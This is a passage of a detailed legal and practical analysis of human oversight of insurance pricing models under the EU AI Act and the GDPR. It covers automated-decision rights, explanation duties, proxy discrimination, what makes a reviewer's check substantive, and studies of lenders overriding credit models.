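- It makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for when it assessed the system and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Re-estimating the model each year as the vendor intended would not count. Replacing the vendor's equation with a neural network probably would.
- It gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by using a motor insurance model to price health insurance.

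The original vendor must then cooperate with the insurer. Under the July 2026 amendments, this can involve providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor that clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system does not have to cooperate.

An insurer that builds its own model but uses outside suppliers, for instance for software that extracts diagnoses from medical reports, needs a written agreement with them on the information and access it needs to comply. Publicly available free and open-source tools, such as the XGBoost program, are exempt from this requirement.

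The table shows how the main tasks are divided in the two cases, assuming an insurer that buys a model does not become its provider.

| Task | Model built in-house | Model bought from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the oversight measures and design the system to support them | Insurer | Vendor |
| Write the instructions for use | Insurer | Vendor |
| Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Insurer | Insurer |
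| Check the input data that the insurer controls | Insurer | Insurer |
| Monitor the system in use and suspend it if necessary | Insurer | Insurer, which must also inform the vendor of risks |
| Tell customers about the system | Insurer | Insurer |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Insurer | Insurer, using the vendor's information |
| Support AI literacy | Insurer | Each for its own staff |

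### Must a person check every premium?

An insurer could show online applicants an instant price, such as the €280 quote, if the Act only requires that people can oversee the system as a whole, but not if it requires a human check of every premium.

The case for checking every premium is serious. Article 14 exists to protect people's rights, and an error in one customer's data can go unnoticed in the totals. The power to override an output "in any particular situation" also seems of little use if nobody reviews individual cases.

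However, most of the wording suggests that a person need not approve each output. Paragraph 1 requires only that people can oversee the system, and paragraph 4 sets out what overseers must be able to do. Paragraph 3 requires the measures to suit the system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if a person had to confirm every result. Article 26 refers to high-risk systems that "make decisions" as well as those that assist with them, so the legislators evidently expected some systems to decide without a person approving each case.

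The two-person rule for biometric identification further supports the reading that insurers need not have a person verify each result before acting on it. That rule bars the deployer from acting until two people have verified the result, and the legislators wrote no equivalent for insurance. No other paragraph of Article 14 requires even one such check, so the biometric rule does not seem to be adding a second check to a general requirement of one.

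Recital 73, the part of the Act's preamble on oversight, also suggests that an overseer does not necessarily examine every case, because it describes mechanisms that help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene.

The better reading is therefore that the Act does not require a human to check every premium. But monitoring averages is not enough, because overseers must be able to open any individual case and change the result. The oversight must also be effective, so the insurer needs some way of bringing doubtful premiums to overseers' attention. An insurer would struggle to call its oversight effective if its underwriters could correct the false smoking record but would never come across it. Referral rules, checks on samples and customer complaints could all help them find such errors.

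This reading remains untested because the duties do not apply until December 2027, though the European Commission could clarify the matter sooner. Its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised guidelines during 2026 on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explained that the May draft covered only classification and that guidance on compliance would follow. Neither set of guidelines appears to have come out by early December. Insurers have about a year left to design their oversight, and for now they have only the Act's wording and a draft European standard to work from.

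## When can a customer demand a human decision on a premium?

The AI Act probably lets an insurer issue a premium that nobody has checked, but the GDPR sometimes entitles the customer to have a person review it afterwards. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers every kind of automated processing, so a customer can rely on Article 22 whether or not a generalised linear model (GLM) counts as AI. Article 22 also covers motor and home insurance, and older pricing systems that the AI Act exempts.

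Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, data protection authorities read this as a prohibition with exceptions, rather than a right that applies only when someone objects. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has since agreed, so an insurer needs a valid exception before it makes such a decision.

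### Where the word "meaningful" comes from

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person really decides the premium. Lawyers often say that the person's involvement must be "meaningful", a word that comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), not from Article 22 itself. The Working Party was the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines. Article 14 of the AI Act says instead that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively".

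Under the guidelines, human oversight of a decision must be more than token. *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a note by the law firm Hunton, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the customer. The campaign group Privacy International (2017) welcomed the draft's statement that companies cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

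The draft distinguished between a person who uses an automatically generated profile to decide on a loan and an algorithm that decides and sends the result directly to the applicant. Privacy International wanted a clearer line between the two. Many insurance sales fall in between. An adviser who types in a customer's answers and reads out a price of €480 has not decided anything. An underwriter who could change the price but routinely accepts it is harder to classify, though the guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if the person has no actual influence on the result.

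The two standards also differ in scope, because "meaningful" in the GDPR standard applies to a decision about one customer, while "effectively" in Article 14 applies to the oversight of a system. An actuary who compares predicted with actual deaths and can switch the model off may provide effective oversight, but each online quote is still a solely automated decision.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that its employees were meaningfully involved in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a netzpolitik.org article, reports that four drivers challenged their deactivations after Uber's systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found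 that Uber had not shown that the employees had a real influence on the outcome, and it considered their role little more than symbolic.

The ruling does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and losing one's work is more serious than paying a higher premium. But the ruling suggests that an insurer can't satisfy a court just by describing a procedure with two reviewers.

### When is a premium "similarly significant"?

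The CJEU does not appear to have decided when an insurance premium affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The Working Party's final guidelines, from February 2018, consider whether a decision could seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or exclude them from something. Under them, personalised prices can qualify, for example if they are so high that they effectively bar someone from a product.

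The clearest case for a human decision is an automated refusal of cover. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Being refused private health insurance, or life insurance needed to get a mortgage, can matter at least as much. The case is weaker for optional dental cover that the applicant could buy from several other insurers.

How much a doubled premium affects a customer depends on the amount and the customer's alternatives. If a €280 annual life insurance premium doubled, the customer would pay about €23 more a month, which most people could afford. If a €4,000 health insurance premium doubled, many customers would have to give up their cover. A customer might escape a high price by switching insurers, but not if the other insurers all buy the same risk score.

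A 3% rise is almost certainly too small to entitle a customer to a human decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It would add €8.40 to the life premium and €120 to the health premium. Ten such rises in a row would increase a premium by 34%, but Article 22 applies to each decision separately.

Article 22 also covers decisions with legal effects, so in theory a customer could demand a human decision without meeting the threshold, because raising the premium on an existing policy changes what the customer owes. On that reading, even a 3% rise would qualify. I don't expect a court to go that far, because the words "similarly significantly" imply that the legal effects should be serious too.

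The threshold also does not depend on whether the premium is wrong. A customer with a serious heart condition may have a right to human intervention over a doubled premium even if it is accurate. The 50,000 overcharged customers in the earlier regional example probably have no such right. Their overpayment of €20 is about 7% of the premium, and nothing on their screens shows that the correct price is €280.

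### The exceptions, and the stricter rule for health data

A company may make a significant decision automatically only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has given explicit consent. Ireland's Data Protection Commission summarises these conditions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

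If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent to automate the decision, the customer can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The customer can use these rights after the automated decision, so the insurer can still show an instant price. The reviewer must be able to change the premium but does not have to lower it. If the insurer relies on a law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

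Bird & Bird notes that data protection authorities interpret contractual necessity narrowly. Insurers priced policies by hand for a long time, which suggests that instant quotes are convenient rather than necessary. But the €280 premium includes a margin of only €20, and half an hour of an underwriter's time could cost more than that. An insurer that sells cheap policies to thousands of people online can reasonably argue that it could not offer them without automated pricing.

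Insurers cannot rely on that argument for most life and health insurance. Under Article 22(4), an insurer cannot base a significant automated decision on health data just because the decision is necessary for a contract. It needs either the customer's explicit consent or an EU or national law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case it must have suitable safeguards.

Under the GDPR's preamble, health data includes information about disease risk. In Lindenapotheke, a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the CJEU held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even without a prescription. An insurer that uses shopping records could therefore fall under the stricter rule even if it asks no medical questions.

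Consent must also be freely given. If an insurer refuses to consider anyone who does not agree to automated pricing, a court could find that customers had no real choice. The insurer can reduce this risk by offering a choice between an instant automated quote and a slower one from an underwriter, at no extra charge. A customer can then get a human decision by choosing the underwriter, without having to show that the premium affects them significantly. The insurer should offer this choice to everyone who provides health data, because it does not know in advance whose premium will be high.

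### National rules for insurance

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act contains an exception for insurers, but it concerns benefits under an insurance contract, such as claims payments. An insurer may decide automatically if it grants the customer's request in full. It may also do so when it applies binding fee scales for medical treatment, but if it does not grant the request in full, the customer must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Insurers may use health data for these decisions.

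As worded, section 37 does not help an insurer that calculates a new customer's premium. Its scope is almost the opposite of the AI Act's high-risk category, which covers pricing but not claims.

Other countries have rules on insurers' use of health data that do mention risk assessment or insurance policies, including section 50 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 and Article 30 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR. But a law that lets insurers use health data doesn't necessarily let them make automated decisions with it. An insurer that wants to make such decisions without the customer's consent has to check that the national law meets the conditions of both Article 22(2) and Article 22(4) of the GDPR.

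### When a vendor's score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, a bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU rejected that argument, so an insurer that buys risk scores may be wrong to assume that its vendor only supplies information.

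The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* shows that the CJEU feared companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as a decision.

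If a vendor scores life insurance applicants from 1 to 100 and the insurer refuses nearly everyone above 80, the vendor is probably making a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though it never deals with the applicants. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not only the lender, must comply, and the same reasoning would apply to this vendor.

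That creates a problem for the vendor, because the contract exception refers to a contract between the customer and the company responsible for the decision. The vendor has no contract with the applicant, so it would need explicit consent or a suitable law authorising the decision, and its staff would have to handle requests for human intervention. But if the vendor only processes data on the insurer's instructions, the insurer is responsible under the GDPR for both the scoring and the refusal.

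It is less clear how SCHUFA applies to a score that changes a price. If a poor score raises expected claims from €200 to €210, the customer pays €290 instead of €280. The formula follows the score exactly, but the effect is too small to matter. If the score doubles expected claims, the premium rises to €480 and the customer has a better case. If an underwriter weighs the score against a medical report and sometimes departs from the score, the customer will find it harder to argue that the insurer relied on it too strongly.

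The ruling also matters to insurers that build their own models. If underwriters confirm nearly all of a model's refusals, an applicant could argue that the model made the decision. The insurer might reply that underwriters agree because the model is usually right. A high rate of agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is true.

### Explaining a premium

Customers who want to contest an automated premium need to know how the insurer arrived at it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU clarified what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The case reached court despite the small sum, but the CJEU was asked about the explanation,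 not whether the refusal was significant.

The explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes this as explaining the procedure and principles rather than disclosing the algorithm. Sending a customer a GLM's equation would therefore not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

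That approach suits insurance well. The insurer could tell the applicant whose records wrongly list her as a smoker that her premium is €480 and that a non-smoker with otherwise identical data would pay €280. She would see the mistake at once. The insurer can produce the same comparison with a neural network by running it twice and changing only the smoking entry. Choosing which facts to change is harder when several interact.

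If a vendor's score is the decision, the vendor owes the customer an explanation too, as Dun & Bradstreet did. A vendor that considers its method a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the vendor's. An insurer that buys scores should make sure its contract gives it enough information to answer customers itself.

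### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a person made the decision. If an underwriter refuses a health insurance applicant after properly considering a pricing model's output, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Under Article 86, the applicant can still ask the insurer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

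The right in Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and as under the GDPR, it is unclear whether a doubled premium does. The customer must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a review or a different price.

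Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a customer whose premium is fully automated would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 also probably won't help customers whose insurer uses an unchanged model from before December 2027, because the AI Act exempts older systems.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The package's AI Act amendments are already in force, but its GDPR amendments are not.

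Critics focused on two changes. The first was to the structure of the article. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, said that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions. The second was that contractual necessity would no longer depend on whether a person could have made the decision instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warned that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depended on it. That would largely settle whether instant quotes are necessary for an online insurer.

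The member states seem to have accepted the second change but not the first. The digital rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, that a Council draft no longer appeared to alter the article's structure. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, still describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also says that a company may automate a decision even if a human could take it, and should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

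The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The June draft's change to contractual necessity would mainly help insurers that price without health data, such as motor insurers, because the contract exception would still not be enough for decisions based on health data.

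| Provision | Who holds the right or duty | What triggers it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The customer has the right. The company responsible for the decision must respect it, and this can be a vendor. | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, in any type of insurance | A ban unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. |
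| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider has the duty. | A high-risk AI system, whatever the size of an individual premium | A system that people can effectively oversee, but no right for a customer to demand a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The customer has the right, and the deployer must respond. | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the customer considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it |

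## What separates a substantive review from a nominal one?

The AI Act and the GDPR both call for more than a reviewer's signature, but neither explains in detail what a good review involves. A review is nominal if the person approving an output lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change it. In a substantive review, the person is able to find and correct errors in the output, and does so when there are any. Both kinds of review can leave the same record. When an underwriter approves a correct premium of €280, the file shows one approval whether the underwriter studied the application or just clicked a button.

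*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People have to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an insurer has to ask whether fewer customers end up with a wrong or unlawful price, because the number of reviewers is little evidence of effectiveness.

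Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at what the overseer needs, and name four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation and the available remedies;
- self-control, meaning that the person can decide what to do and follow through;
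- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

One argument is that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. It follows that an insurer can't fairly blame an underwriter for missing an error if the insurer withheld the information or authority needed to correct it.

For a review of a premium to be substantive, the reviewer needs access to the inputs and reasons behind the price, the competence and time to assess them, authority to change the price, and freedom from pressure to approve it. The review must also affect what the customer pays.

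### One wrong premium, two reviewers

In the earlier examples, a 40-year-old applicant's life insurance premium rises from €280 to €480 because the system wrongly lists her as a smoker. Suppose the insurer's software entered the wrong code when transferring her answers into the pricing system, and the insurer refers the case to an underwriter.

An underwriter, Anna, sees a price of €480 and a green "in range" flag. The flag means that the price lies between the lowest and highest premiums the insurer normally charges people of the customer's age for this cover. €480 is within that range because it is the correct price for a 40-year-old smoker. A range check can catch a misplaced decimal point that turns €280 into €2,800, but not an error that charges one customer the price that would be correct for another.

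Anna may have full authority to change the price but no sensible way to use it. Suppose she sees 1,000 quotes of €480, ten of which contain this error, and nothing on her screen distinguishes those ten from the rest. If she cut every quote to €280, she would save the ten customers a total of €2,000 and undercharge the other 990 by a total of €198,000. She could ask for the file, but if the insurer doesn't let her open it, she can only approve.

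Ben has a better screen. It shows the inputs, which list the applicant as a smoker, and the main factors in the price, the largest of which is smoking at €200. It also shows that a non-smoker with otherwise identical data would be quoted €280, and it includes her medical record, in which her doctor states that she has never smoked. Ben notices the contradiction and opens the original application, where she ticked "non-smoker". He corrects the entry and reruns the model, which gives €280.

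Without the medical record, the rest of the screen would have given Ben a clear explanation of a wrong price, namely that the premium is high because she smokes. Tools that explain a model describe what it did with its inputs, not whether the inputs are true. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) of the AI Act calls for overseers who can interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. An insurer could therefore follow Article 14(4) closely and still leave its underwriters unable to find this error. The main factors and the comparison price show Ben which fact to check first and how much money depends on it.

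Ben should also report the mistake to whoever maintains the software, which may have misread the same code on other applications. Gaube and colleagues include such reports in their framework because someone who reviews individual cases often can't fix the system itself.

### Why a good screen is not enough

Ben needs the competence to understand what he sees. Sterz and colleagues don't make competence a separate condition because its role is to help a person meet the other four. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) note, for example, that the normal range for haemoglobin, which doctors measure to detect anaemia, differs between men and women. The same reading can be normal for a woman and low for a man. An underwriter reviewing medical files who didn't know this might see two different prices for the same reading and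 "correct" one that was right.

Reviewers' competence can also fade. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the task and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, a new underwriter may never learn what an ordinary application looks like if the model prices all of them.

Ben needs enough time to use the information on his screen. If he takes 15 minutes to compare a medical report with an application, he can review 28 cases in a seven-hour day. If the insurer expects 84, he has five minutes for each and will probably skip the report, which leaves him little better off than Anna.

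The order in which Ben sees the evidence and the system's answer also matters. A person who sees the answer first tends to notice evidence that fits it, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting reviewers form their own view before they see the output, though people who have to think first tend to like the system less. Few underwriters could calculate a premium in their heads, but Ben could read the medical report and classify the applicant as a standard or raised risk before he sees the system's figure of €480.

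Ben needs enough authority to correct the errors he is likely to find. Insurers may limit how far an underwriter can depart from the model's price. With a 10% limit, Ben could reduce a €480 price only to €432, and the applicant would still overpay by €152. Such a limit makes sense for matters of judgement, such as how serious an old back injury is, but not for factual mistakes.

Pressure to approve can make a review nominal even when the other conditions for a substantive one are met. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Conflicting roles are a subtler problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. An underwriter whose bonus depends on the profitability of the policies has a similar conflict, since correcting an overcharge reduces the insurer's income.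 The AI Act covers the overseer's incentives least well. It requires competence, training, authority and support, but contains little about the overseer's motives or how pay affects them.

Lastly, the correction has to reach the customer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An insurer could create one by accident if Ben's correction went into a notes field while the billing system kept charging €480. An override that is merely expensive or unpopular is not a pseudo-option, because Ben can still choose it.

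A review can be nominal if it lacks any one of the six requirements. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. How much of each requirement a reviewer needs depends on the case. A possible refusal of health insurance deserves more time and expertise than a €20 difference in the price of optional dental cover.

### When every fact in the file is correct

Suppose Ben reviews a premium of €320 for another healthy 40-year-old non-smoker. The applicant's postcode has raised expected claims from €200 to €240. Ben confirms the address, finds nothing wrong in the medical record and approves the price. He has done his job well, but the postcode may be a proxy for the applicant's ethnic origin.

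EIOPA uses the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where an insurer infers a sensitive characteristic that it may not use, such as ethnicity, from one that seems legitimate, such as location. EIOPA's opinion doesn't cover high-risk systems, such as those used in life and health pricing, but the problem is the same there.

Ben could look up whether the earlier applicant smoked, but he can't check a premium that way. To judge the €40 postcode charge, he would need to know who lives in those postcodes and whether they die earlier. He would also need to know whether the difference remains after the model adjusts for smoking and health, and whether a less harmful factor would predict deaths equally well. None of this is in the applicant's file. Even the insurer's own claims data may not help much because, as with the overcharged region, it can take years to tell a real difference in deaths from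 chance.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes between inaccurate and unfair outputs. This matters in insurance pricing because a price can be accurate and still be unlawful, as insurers learned from an EU ruling on sex discrimination.

### Test-Achats and the rule on proxies

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums for individual men and women, but it let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the European Commission, all member states allowed insurers to use sex in life insurance. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down this exemption because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore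 sex when setting individual premiums for new contracts.

Women live longer than men on average, so a life insurance model that uses sex can predict deaths better than one that doesn't. The ruling did not depend on those statistics being wrong, so a reviewer can't defend a direct use of sex by showing that it makes predictions more accurate.

The law is more flexible about factors that are only correlated with sex. The European Commission accepts them if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but not for a driver's height or weight. In life insurance, weight can be a real risk factor because obesity affects how long people live, so a reviewer has to consider what a factor is supposed to predict before judging it.

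A reviewer can test a suspected proxy for sex by looking at men and women separately. Suppose that men make 13 motor claims a year per 100 drivers and women make seven, whatever their weight. If five in six heavy drivers are men and five in six light drivers are women, heavy drivers average 12 claims and light drivers eight. Weight appears to predict claims, but only because it is correlated with sex, and it predicts nothing among men alone or women alone.

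This test requires data on many customers, including their sex. The European Commission says insurers may still collect and use such data for internal risk assessment and to monitor their whole portfolio, as long as individual premiums don't differ because of it. A factor that passes the test can still be unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The insurer must then show that the factor is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

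### A postcode factor under review

A Dutch case shows how much work such a review can take. In 2012, Dazure launched Finvita, a term life policy whose price depended partly on the average income in the customer's postcode. An MP asked whether this was a form of discrimination (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Merkies (SP) aan de minister van Financiën*, 2014). Dazure then sought advice from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which published its findings in *Advies aan Dazure B.V. over premiedifferentiatie op basis van postcode* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2014).

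A 40-year-old non-smoker buying €100,000 of cover over 25 years paid €19.40 a month in the poorest postcodes and €13.58 in the richest. According to national statistics, 9% of people of non-Western origin lived in the richest postcodes, compared with 20% of everyone else. In the second-poorest group of postcodes, the figures were 24% and 10%. The institute concluded that the pricing indirectly disadvantaged people by ethnic origin.

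The institute nevertheless found the pricing justified. Two outside experts confirmed that income was a good predictor of life expectancy, even though it did not necessarily cause people to live longer. At 40, men in the lowest income group could expect to live another 36.2 years, and men in the highest another 43.4. The institute also considered alternatives such as education, which the experts thought was a better predictor. But using education would have disadvantaged the same people and been harder to check.

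The conclusion is open to challenge on proportionality. The institute put the largest price difference at about 30%, because customers in the richest postcodes paid that much less than those in the poorest. The same gap means that customers in the poorest postcodes paid 43% more than those in the richest. Dazure said the difference in the risk of death was even larger but, as the institute noted, gave no evidence. The advice also applied Dutch law to one product, so it doesn't approve postcode pricing in general.

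Even with good data, a reviewer has to decide what counts as fair. EIOPA's examples of fairness measures include demographic parity, which requires each group to receive the favourable outcome at the same rate. Finvita would fail this measure if the favourable outcome were the lowest price. But EIOPA warns that such measures can conflict with actuarial fairness, under which people with the same risk pay the same price. Finvita didn't fully meet that standard either, because a high earner in a poor postcode paid a price based on the neighbours' average income.

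Software can do part of this analysis for the person who reviews individual cases. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor that alerts people to outputs that may be unfair, so they know which to check. An alert could have prompted Ben to check the €320 premium more closely, but someone else would still have had to decide whether the insurer may use the postcode factor at all.

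### Matching the review to the error

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight, which Ben performs, deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at the system's performance over many cases and can lead to a new model or a different way of working. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when a compliance officer orders the removal of an unlawful factor.

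One person can have a role in several layers, but the insurer has to specify who does what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between them. In insurance, an underwriter might assume an actuary has checked the postcode factor, while the actuary assumes underwriters would report odd prices.

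The table compares three kinds of review for six types of error. A portfolio review compares premiums and claims across many customers. Drift means a model becomes less accurate as conditions change, such as when a new treatment makes an illness less deadly.

| Error | Review of one customer's file | Review of a factor or model | Review of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input: the system lists a non-smoker as a smoker | Yes, if the reviewer sees the original documents | No | Only if the mistake affects many customers |
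| Missing circumstance: surgery has repaired a heart defect, but the model knows only the diagnosis | Yes, if the reviewer has medical knowledge | Only if the circumstance is common enough to add to the model | Unlikely |
| Model error: the model overstates deaths in one region by a tenth | No, because each price looks normal | Yes, by testing predictions against other data | Yes, given enough claims |
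| Unlawful proxy: a factor stands in for ethnic origin or sex | No | Yes, with statistical and legal analysis | It can show who pays more, but not whether the law allows it |
| Drift: the model still assumes that an illness is as deadly as before | Rarely, if an expert notices outdated assumptions | Yes, by testing on recent data | Yes, by comparing predicted and actual claims over time |
| Commercial mark-up: a loyal customer pays a margin of €50 instead of €20 | Yes, if the screen separates the margin from expected claims | Yes, by reading the pricing rules | Yes, by comparing margins between groups |

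The mark-up differs from the other errors because the insurer chose it. Ben may see that €50 of a €310 renewal premium is margin, but he can't call it a mistake unless the insurer has set a limit. Managers and compliance staff are responsible for setting that limit.

### The cost of discretion

Giving reviewers more power does not automatically improve prices, because they can also change premiums that were right. Suppose underwriters review 1,000 premiums, of which 20 are wrong. They correct 15 of the 20 but wrongly change 3% of the 980 correct ones, or about 29. The insurer now has about 34 wrong premiums instead of 20. If the underwriters wrongly changed only 1%, it would have about 15. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard of oversight is that people and the system together do better than either would alone. Experiments can test how often real reviewers meet this standard.

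Overrides can also make prices inconsistent. Two underwriters may read the same report on an old back injury and charge different premiums, whereas a fixed model produces the same price from the same information. Customers with a persistent adviser may get more reductions than those who apply alone. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme example of a racist overseer who overrides a university admission system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They also note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed.

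Underwriters who can override a model's price can bring back discrimination that the insurer has removed from the model. An underwriter who reduces a woman's premium because women live longer uses sex to set an individual price, which EU law forbids whether a person or a model does it. Insurers should therefore include overrides in their portfolio reviews and check whether some groups get more favourable changes than others.

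They can also treat facts and judgement differently. Ben should be free to change a price by any amount to correct a false smoking record, while a large reduction based on his view of a back injury could need a colleague's agreement. Asking him for a written reason makes an override easier to check, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a wrong output alone if they have to file a report each time they change one. An insurer could ask for a short reason for approvals too, so that approving is no longer easier.

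## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes, but no published experiment appears to measure how many wrong life or health premiums underwriters find. The closest studies follow loan officers, hotel managers and fashion retailers who can change a model's recommendation. Most of these studies measure profit or how often people agree with the model, not how many errors they catch. A manager who accepts nearly every recommendation may be overlooking mistakes or may have a good model.

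### Lenders who can adjust a credit model

Lending resembles insurance pricing because a lender also has to estimate a customer's risk from incomplete information. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that sell to businesses on credit. A company called Credit2B used a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer. From the end of November 2018, half of the suppliers could raise or lower that limit with a slider. They were told to use it if they had private information about the customer.

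Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The gain came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results, apparently because they offered more credit to win sales.

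The study covered only two months, and Credit2B did not record how people moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They also did not register their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, the pattern makes sense. An underwriter who has read a doctor's letter, like a supplier who knows the customer well, has information the model lacks, but an underwriter who sees only the model's inputs has little to add.

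*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a newer system at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviews the applicant for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The company lent without human review from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back because the model was rejecting too many applicants under a legal cap on interest rates.

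For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit from the officers' decisions with an estimate of what the model's recommendations would have earned. The officers did better than the model in 52% of cases, but on average they lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000. Their bad changes must therefore have lost more than their good ones gained.

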